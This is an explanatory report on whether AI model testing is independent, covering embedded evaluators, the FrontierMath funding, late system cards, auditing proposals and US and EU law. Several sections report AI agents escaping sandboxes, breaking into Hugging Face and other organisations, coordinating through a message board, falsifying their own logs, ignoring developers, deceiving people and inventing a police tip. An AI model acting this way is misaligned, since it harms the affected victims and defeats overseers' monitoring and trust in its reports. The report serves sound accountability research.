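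In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The open letter called for testers to have full editorial control, to disclose the terms of their access, and to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

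### Inside the building

The letter followed promises by several developers to let outsiders work inside their companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

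In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that the pilots fell well short of the promise. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

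Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule stops a tester from publishing rumors as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over information that employees know but nobody has written down. The lack of access to Slack may matter more, because much of the evidence against the asbestos companies came from letters between colleagues, who today would often use chat messages instead.

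### Who owned the FrontierMath problems?

A company can also influence a test by paying for the questions. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only that day that OpenAI had funded the collection, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known.

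In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding until around the time of the o3 announcement. He acknowledged that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to tell the contributors. Epoch said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and could see most of the solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on them, but only verbally. Epoch was also preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

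None of this proves that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The secrecy was a fault even if OpenAI earned the score fairly, because readers who thought the test was independent had no reason to ask who could see the answers. OpenAI had an interest in a high score because FrontierMath tests mathematical skill, whereas a developer that wants to avoid costly safeguards has an interest in a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation.

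Epoch AI now lists every donation of $70,000 or more. The list includes a $70,000 grant for FrontierMath from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, made in March 2025. Coefficient Giving also gave Epoch more than $22 million in October 2026, so Epoch depends heavily on one donor, but the public can see that it does.

### Testing what the public can use

After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested the public version on FrontierMath and got a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had used more computing power and a different version of the model, and Epoch had used an updated set of problems, so the gap does not show that OpenAI invented its result. Epoch's test gave people deciding whether to use o3 a score for the version they could buy, and Epoch did not need OpenAI's permission to produce it.

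Few outsiders could examine asbestos workers' X-rays and employment records, and they would have needed decades to collect their own. But anyone with an account can question a released AI model and publish the answers the next day. A developer that understates what its model can do therefore runs a real risk of being proved wrong.

But testing the public product has drawbacks. Safeguards can make a model look less capable than it is, and usage limits can leave testers with too few attempts for a reliable result. Charnock and colleagues add that testers need continued access to the same version to check an earlier result, but developers often replace it. Public testing also happens after release, when the model may already have caused harm.

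AI models can cause harm before they are released. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer may also use a model for its own research for months without selling it, and the records of what the model does are as private as Johns-Manville's X-rays were.

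The public also can't access model versions without safeguards. Anyone can try to get around a released model's safeguards, but failure may only mean that the safeguards work.

The new agreements let a few outsiders see some of what developers keep private. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If it finds something alarming in that model, it can give a full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it cannot publish the result.

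## Have AI developers hidden or missed what their own tests showed?

AI developers have missed dangerous behaviour in their own tests, sometimes for months, and have released models without the expected safety reports. They have also published many results that made their models look bad. There is much less evidence that any of them knowingly suppressed a finding that a model was dangerous, and most of it comes from former or unnamed staff rather than documents.

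Suppressing test results would be more serious than publishing them late or failing to notice a problem. A company that publishes late can still be honest, and one that hasn't noticed a problem can't be hiding it, although it may be to blame for not looking.

### Bad news that developers published

Before its limited release of Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic reported that a researcher had encouraged an early version to escape from a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from other systems, and send the researcher a message. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026), the model did both and then, without being asked, worked out how to get broad internet access. Anthropic has also published case studies of models altering records and hiding a change to software code.

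OpenAI has also disclosed problems with its own models. On 20 July 2026, it described pausing an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted this the next day. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that one model had searched GitHub for leaked passwords to other companies' services, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. Another had written itself instructions to ignore messages from its developers.

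OpenAI wrote in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* that it had observed the six behaviours in the previous six months. But the earliest incident, in which a model uploaded files to a public website without asking the user, happened in October 2025, eleven months before the announcement. OpenAI may have noticed it only in the spring.

OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. Any employee can report an incident and, if overruled, appeal to senior leaders, so the company still makes the final decision.

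These publications are good evidence that neither company hides every unwelcome result. But each company chose what to release, so we can't tell from them what share of such results becomes public. Some bad news also has commercial value, because breaking out of a sandbox makes a model sound capable.

### Late and missing system cards

The best-known cases of late or missing system cards date from 2025:

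- **Google** released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March and published a short report on it about three weeks later. The company told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. When 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international safety commitment, it replied that it was keeping its commitments.
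- **OpenAI** launched its research tool, deep research, to its highest-paying subscribers on 2 February and published the system card on 25 February, when it opened the tool to more customers. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not at the frontier and so would not get one.
- **xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July and published a report on it about six weeks later. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations but had not shared the results.

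A late card is weak evidence of a bad result, because a company rushing to release a model will also be late with the paperwork. But until the card appeared, customers had to trust that the company had done the tests and that the model had passed. OpenAI's reply about GPT-4.1 also shows that a developer can avoid publishing a report by deciding that a model doesn't need one.

Disclosure had improved by late 2026, at least for models on sale. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

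However, developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that never goes on sale may never get one. OpenAI had no plans to sell the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI missed or underestimated several warnings in the two months before the break-in. It was training and testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, in sandboxes meant to control their access to the internet. The agents could download software through an internal store, and many of them used the same login. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following sequence for 2026:

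- **May:** Agents discovered that they could leave one another messages in the store. By 26 May some had also used a flaw in it to reach the internet. Around that time an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alarm during a test of hacking ability. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
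- **4 and 5 July:** The agents' activity made the store unavailable. Investigators found that agents had gained an administrator's control over it, so OpenAI took it offline and fixed the flaws it knew about.
- **7 July:** OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. Within two days agents had found another flaw and were on the internet again.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they took passwords and downloaded private code.

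OpenAI acknowledged that it could have acted sooner on some of the early signs. People in the company had seen the main warnings, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not realised that the message board existed or why it mattered. This was a failure of judgement and communication, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone tried to keep the warnings secret.

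Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords among the files. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI published its first account of the incident on 21 July.

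That was quick, but OpenAI had little to gain by waiting, because the victim had already gone public and had evidence that pointed to OpenAI. The company's account of the warnings in May and June is better evidence of openness, since outsiders were unlikely to learn about them otherwise.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The missed warnings seem likely to matter in that case, and OpenAI itself published many of them.

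### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at the company in late July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

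The investigation changed the explanation of the attack. In July, OpenAI (2026) had written that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers. They wrongly believed the scoring system would also check how they got those answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks.

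METR also found that agents had researched how to falsify the logs of their own actions, and that about 7% of the logs it evaluated contained small falsifications. A developer may therefore be completely open with investigators and still give them misleading records.

OpenAI limited METR's review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the logs METR read were from 7 July or later. The review's scope did not include the incidents in May or OpenAI's handling of its own investigation. METR could describe how the agents behaved, but the public has only OpenAI's account of which warnings its staff saw and what they did about them.

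OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from cuts METR described in the text. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR also disclosed that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions. A reader can reasonably trust the main findings and still suspect that METR chose gentler wording or emphasis than it otherwise would have.

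### What Anthropic found when it looked

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the logs of its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. Irregular, an outside tester, had built the tests. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models that the machines had no internet access.

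In one case, a model uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The library's security system removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real computers had installed and run it.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and at first found six that had led to a break-in. It had missed these runs earlier because it watched some high-risk tests live but generally checked only a sample of logs afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had paid too little attention to tests in its monitoring, especially those run by outside firms.

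Sampling is a poor way to find such rare events. Anthropic eventually counted seven runs that led to break-ins. If it had checked a random share *s* of its logs, the chance that the sample included at least one of the seven would have been:

1 − (1 − *s*)⁷

A 1% sample gives about a 7% chance, and a 10% sample gives about a 52% chance. Even then, the reviewer would have had to recognise what the model was doing.

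Anthropic found the seventh run in August, before METR's outside review began, while gathering logs for the reviewers. The run was in a set of logs that Anthropic's first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems in January. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September, after searching about 481 million logs and finding nothing else as serious.

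Anthropic wrote in July that one model had got into a database and extracted passwords. In its September report, it added that the model had also downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. It also withdrew much of its July explanation, which had treated the incidents mainly as operational failures by models that believed they were in a simulation.

Anthropic's researchers later reran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the log, adding clearer signs each time that the internet was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

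Anthropic's first account was therefore too favourable to its model. The company blamed its wish to publish quickly, which is plausible because it had found the incidents less than a week before publishing. It publicly corrected the account within six weeks, and the correction made its model look worse.

### An outside discovery and a false murder tip

In one of the 2026 cases, an outside tester found the problem and published it. The UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 for hacking ability and had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Liu and Gold reported for CNN that it had used fake identities to deceive people and tried to plant malicious code.

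The institute published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic's detailed analysis followed in October. This is good evidence that a government tester can publicise a serious fault in a developer's model. But the institute tested a version that lacked the usual safeguards against hacking and that the public could not have tested.

On 9 October Anthropic described some less serious behaviour by its models during tests and internal use. The models had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, got round restrictions on data and used link-shortening services to evade a limit on one of their tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and called the effects minimal. Readers can't easily check its account because it didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to protect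 their systems.

Details of one case soon became public. On 18 July Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one of them, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model made up an eyewitness account and submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police nine days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police had not known about the tip. Their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so it did not mislead any detectives. The Business Times reported that the police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay occurred because Anthropic had not noticed the tip, and there is no evidence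 that the company withheld the discovery for long.

### Would anyone else have found out?

| Incident | Date in 2026 | When the developer noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Linked to OpenAI's agents on 20 July | Break-in announced on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Three sets of break-ins by Claude models | From April | 23 to 24 July | 30 July |
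| Break-ins by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knew about the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. They wrote that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents or required anyone to report them.

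This is an overstatement in the case of Hugging Face, which had detected and announced the attack and collected evidence that might have identified OpenAI. It is much closer to the truth in Anthropic's case. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In Philadelphia, the police had the false tip in their records but no reason to suspect that an AI model had written it.

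Anthropic deserves more credit for its July disclosure than OpenAI does for its own, because Anthropic could probably have kept its incidents secret for longer. Even so, it could not have counted on secrecy, since it had already told its testing partner and begun notifying the victims. Anthropic started looking because of OpenAI's announcement, and without it might have taken many more months to find the January and April incidents.

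### What staff have alleged

The best-documented allegation of silencing concerns departing OpenAI staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that they risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former staff from them.

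In this case there were documents, and OpenAI admitted that the terms existed. The terms could have kept a former employee from revealing a danger, but they covered all criticism. They do not show that OpenAI had a particular test result to hide.

The following month, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the American financial regulator about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures. California's 2026 law protects staff who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

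Other staff have complained about limits on research:

- **OpenAI's policy research.** Miles Brundage, a senior adviser who left in October 2024, wrote that the limits on what he could publish had become too much for him. He also thought some limits were reasonable in a company and had helped to write OpenAI's own.
- **Google DeepMind's papers.** In April 2025 the Financial Times quoted current and former researchers who said that the company had made publication harder. One said it had blocked research that might make its Gemini models look bad beside a rival's. The same person said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which suggests that avoiding disputes was part of the motive. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws.
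- **OpenAI's economic research.** In December 2025 Wired reported claims by people familiar with the matter that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on the harm AI might do to the economy. At least two members of the research team had left. OpenAI said that it had expanded its economic research.

The complaint about Gemini comes closest of these to describing a suppressed, unwelcome test result. But it rests on anonymous testimony and seems to concern how well the model performed, not whether it was dangerous. Brundage's account is more reliable because he put his name to it, but he did not claim OpenAI had hidden a danger.

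A more serious allegation against an AI developer concerns its virtual reality headsets, not its AI models. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that researchers at Meta had interviewed a family in Germany about the headsets. A teenager told them that strangers had made sexual advances to his younger brother, who was under ten. Two of the researchers said their boss then ordered them to delete the recording and their notes. Meta denied suppressing research and said privacy law required it to delete data collected from young children without a parent's consent.

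If the researchers' account is accurate, someone at Meta, a large AI developer, ordered the destruction of evidence that a product was harming children. That would show that such an order can be given at a modern technology company, but not that Meta or anyone else has given one about an AI model.

### No known order to delete a danger finding

As of early December 2026, no AI developer was known to have ordered anyone to delete a finding that a model was dangerous. The asbestos sponsors knew about the tumours when they ordered the deletion in 1948. In the documented AI cases, developers failed to notice something, played down a warning or published late. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November assessment, but METR was free to tell readers about the removal and did so.

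How much this absence proves depends on how likely a suppressed finding would be to leak. Suppose that, before looking for evidence, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular developer has suppressed a danger finding. Let *q* be the chance that such an act would have become public by now. If nothing has become public, the probability of suppression falls to:

0.2 × (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − 0.2 × *q*)

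The absence of a known case lowers the probability from 20% to about 2% if nine in ten such acts would have become public, but only to about 18% if one in ten would have.

Nobody knows the true value of *q*, but the sponsors' letters became public only decades later, when lawsuits forced companies to open their files. AI developers' internal messages are also mostly private. California's lawsuit may make some of OpenAI's public, though the state alleges poor safeguards, not suppressed research.

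Staff often move between rival AI companies, several have spoken to reporters, and outsiders can test released models, all of which makes secrets harder to keep. But if a developer uses a model only internally, the public would have to rely on the developer, its staff or the few outsiders with access for information about it.

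## What would make the testing of AI models independent?

The Saranac Laboratory was an outside tester, but its sponsors used their ownership of the results to keep the cancer findings out of print. Moving a test to another organisation changes little if the company still chooses what to test, owns the results and decides whether to hire the tester again.

### Fixing the tests in advance

Before testing starts, the developer and the tester could write down which threshold they are testing, which tasks and tools they will use, how many attempts they will allow, and what score would count as crossing the threshold. They would give the plan to someone outside the company and publish it with the results. Leading medical journals have had a similar rule since 2005, when they began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance.

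A plan of this kind stops people from choosing the analysis after they have seen the scores. Suppose a model's ability is exactly at a threshold, so that any fair test has an even chance of putting it below. A developer that runs five independent versions of the test, and can report whichever it likes, will get at least one reassuring result about 97% of the time:

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Five versions of the same test would usually agree more often than this, so the real advantage would be smaller.

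A test plan set in advance can allow additions, as long as the testers also report the original results and explain what they changed. This answers the main objection to such plans, which is that nobody can foresee everything. A model may show an unexpected ability halfway through testing, and tests can become too easy to be useful, as Anthropic found when Claude Opus 4.6 scored near the maximum on most of the company's automated research tests. A rigid plan would leave testers measuring the wrong thing. The tasks have to stay secret so that developers cannot train models on them. An outsider could hold a sealed copy to show later that nobody had altered them.

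Independence also depends on who writes the test plan. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should be able to define their own measures and criteria instead of merely approving the company's. A tester limited to the company's list can do flawless work without ever examining the danger that matters. For example, Brown's five questions for Saranac were all about asbestosis, not cancer.

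### Opening the raw data

A summary of test results depends on which runs somebody chose to include. An outside tester needs the full list of runs, including failed and abandoned ones, and permission to read the logs and repeat some tests on the same version of the model. Random sampling makes this affordable. If a developer had misdescribed 5% of its runs, a tester who checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them:

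1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The same sample would almost certainly miss something as rare as the handful of test runs in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Finding those requires searching every run. Sampling also cannot reveal a run that is missing from the list, and a company can leave records out deliberately. Kenneth Smith told Johns-Manville's doctors to write their early diagnoses on notes that somebody would later destroy. A partial remedy is a logging system that lets staff add entries but not delete them, with a copy kept outside the company.

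Developers can fairly object that every extra person who reads sensitive material is a security risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises under strict confidentiality, or having AI summarise it. Companies already give financial auditors and potential buyers this kind of restricted access. AI summaries are less reassuring if the developer's own model writes them, because the auditor would then be relying on the kind of system under examination.

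### A guaranteed right to publish

A law could give testers the right to publish their conclusions after a fixed period, such as 30 days. The developer could require them to remove certain details, such as an unfixed software flaw or the steps for making a weapon, but not a conclusion. The tester would mark every cut, and a regulator would receive the full text. If they disagreed about whether a passage was a detail or a conclusion, an arbitrator would decide within days.

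Some agreements that testers negotiated in late 2026 already contain parts of this. But they depend on developers' consent, and a developer that dislikes one report can offer worse terms next time, which a legal right would prevent.

Giving outside testers a right to publish may make AI companies less candid. If employees expect outsiders to publish their worries, they may stop writing them down, and a company may avoid running tests that it isn't obliged to run. American aviation has partly solved this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs. The right to publish could similarly cover test results and the tester's conclusions but not individual employees' speculation. That would protect frank discussion, though the asbestos companies' private letters were some of the best evidence against them.

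### Letting someone else judge the result

In November 2026 METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic concluded that its newest model had not, and that conclusion stood because Anthropic's own policy lets it make the final decision. An outside body could make such decisions instead, as drug regulators do. Or the developer could decide, and a reviewer with the same evidence could publish whether it agrees. A stricter version would treat any model that scores above an agreed level as dangerous unless the reviewer accepts the developer's reasons for thinking otherwise.

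A second opinion helps most when the reviewer is likely to make different mistakes from the developer. Suppose each of them overlooks 20% of genuine crossings. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will overlook only 4%:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

But a review adds little if the reviewer sees only the developer's summary and not the raw evidence. The reviewer will tend to overlook the same crossings, and the figure will stay close to 20%.

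Reviews also cause delay. If the developer and the reviewer each wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, their errors are unrelated, and either can stop a release, 19% of harmless models will be held up (1 − 0.9²). Regulators get the blame for disasters but seldom for delaying useful products, so they may be too cautious. For most models, it may be enough for the reviewer to publish its disagreement, because customers and governments can respond to it. Publication would do less about a model that a developer uses only internally.

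### Who pays the tester

A rule against paying auditors by result does not stop them from going easy on a company in the hope of more work next year.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes how they changed the terms for a randomly chosen group of factories. Auditors were randomly assigned to these factories and received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than auditors working under the usual terms to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories in this group also cut their pollution.

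The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Smoke is also easier to recheck than an AI model. A technician can measure the same chimney again, but two competent experts may honestly disagree about whether a model "significantly helps" someone make a weapon.

An equivalent for AI would be a levy on developers and a public body that assigns the testers. However, few organisations have the skills, and a random draw could send a specialist in cyberattacks to judge a biological risk. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternative payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but do not settle on one. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

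They also want a waiting period before anyone moves between the industry and its auditors, in either direction. This is a small field. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out its AI law, had more than a dozen writers and advisers. By the time it came out, one had moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. These moves show how hard it would be to staff an auditing industry with people who have no connection to AI developers, though they don't suggest that the report is biased.

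### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a third party's rigorous checking of a developer's systems, practices, and claims about safety and security, using secure access to non-public information. An auditor would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. Findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed, since an accurate report on a model can be out of date within days.

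The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and examines the company more broadly. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

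AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor working at the levels feasible today might well catch a careless developer, but nobody can yet provide the level of assurance needed to catch one that deliberately withholds a finding, as the asbestos sponsors did.

The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more business if audits were mandatory. Readers should keep that interest in mind, as they would a developer's.

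### Licensed verifiers

Freedman and Hadfield support a version with more government involvement. Under the plan they endorsed in August 2026, the government would license independent verification organisations, which would judge whether a company's safety framework kept catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. They expect a market to develop that draws expertise out of the AI companies. Insurers could then use the verifiers' findings to price risks that they now have no trusted way to assess.

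Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes this approach. Fathom wants verifiers to compete and improve their methods, and the government to revoke the licence of any whose work proves unreliable. The Foundation for American Innovation also prefers this approach to writing detailed technical standards into law, because good practice changes quickly.

Competition among verifiers may reward leniency as well as skill. The threat of losing a licence is weak if licences are revoked only after disasters, because disasters are rare. A verifier that passed a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have about a 95% chance of avoiding one for five years (0.99⁵). The government could revoke licences on other evidence, but it would then need its own experts to check the verifiers' work.

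Whether a licensing system works depends on how much checking the regulator can do itself. Freedman and Hadfield point out that Boeing alone does not decide whether a plane is ready to fly. However, American regulators had delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

### What the law requires now

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under the code's safety chapter, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to its own testing. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one already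 assessed, or if it searched early enough for a qualified evaluator and found none.

The developer still chooses the evaluator but must report its assessment to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers. These powers give someone outside the company a way to challenge the developer's conclusion.

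California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk and report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which gives the state some information about models the public cannot test. A false statement about catastrophic risk can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million.

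*Trust but Verify* describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own precautions but lets government bodies check their claims. It argues that California still needs to build more capacity for evaluation.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows a similar model. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report serious safety incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. These frameworks let outsiders see what a company intends to test, but the company still does the testing.

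No federal statute requires outside tests. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) reports that an executive order in June expressly rejected mandatory licensing and favoured voluntary arrangements under which the government sees certain models up to 30 days before release.

### Protection for staff who report dangers

An employee may know about a test that never reached the auditor. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Contracts cannot take away this right. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and keep the employees who use it informed about any investigation.

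The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who finds a worrying result would have to rely on more general laws, and so would someone who took such a result to a newspaper. New York's act has no equivalent protection, although the state's labour law already protects workers who report serious dangers to public safety. Developers that sign the European code promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about serious risks.

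Federal protection for whistleblowers is less certain. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the leading bill in Congress, as introduced in July 2026, gave them no way to report violations.

### The bills before Congress

That bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have created two kinds of outside check. Every large developer would have had to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result. But the developer would have written the framework, so it would have decided much of what the auditor checked, within minimum requirements set by the government. The developer would also have published the audit report itself, after removing sensitive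 material and explaining the cuts.

The largest developers would also have had to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. This requirement would have covered companies that in three years had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models used internally. It would have access to unredacted records and to staff, and would report any limits on that access. At least every six months, it would send its report to the department and the company at the same time. If Saranac had worked on those terms, Brown could not have kept the cancer findings from the government by collecting the drafts.

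The definition of acceptable risk was much vaguer. A verifier would have had to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. An estimate of those benefits is partly a business forecast, and the developer would have most of the information needed to make it.

Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the new version would not override stronger state laws. The July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on outside audits, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out.

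Two other proposals followed in early December. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Transformer reports that the bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors also promised emergency powers to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

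Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so they would no longer make the final decision alone. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had earlier praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside the companies. The first news reports on the bill did not state who would choose and pay its evaluators.

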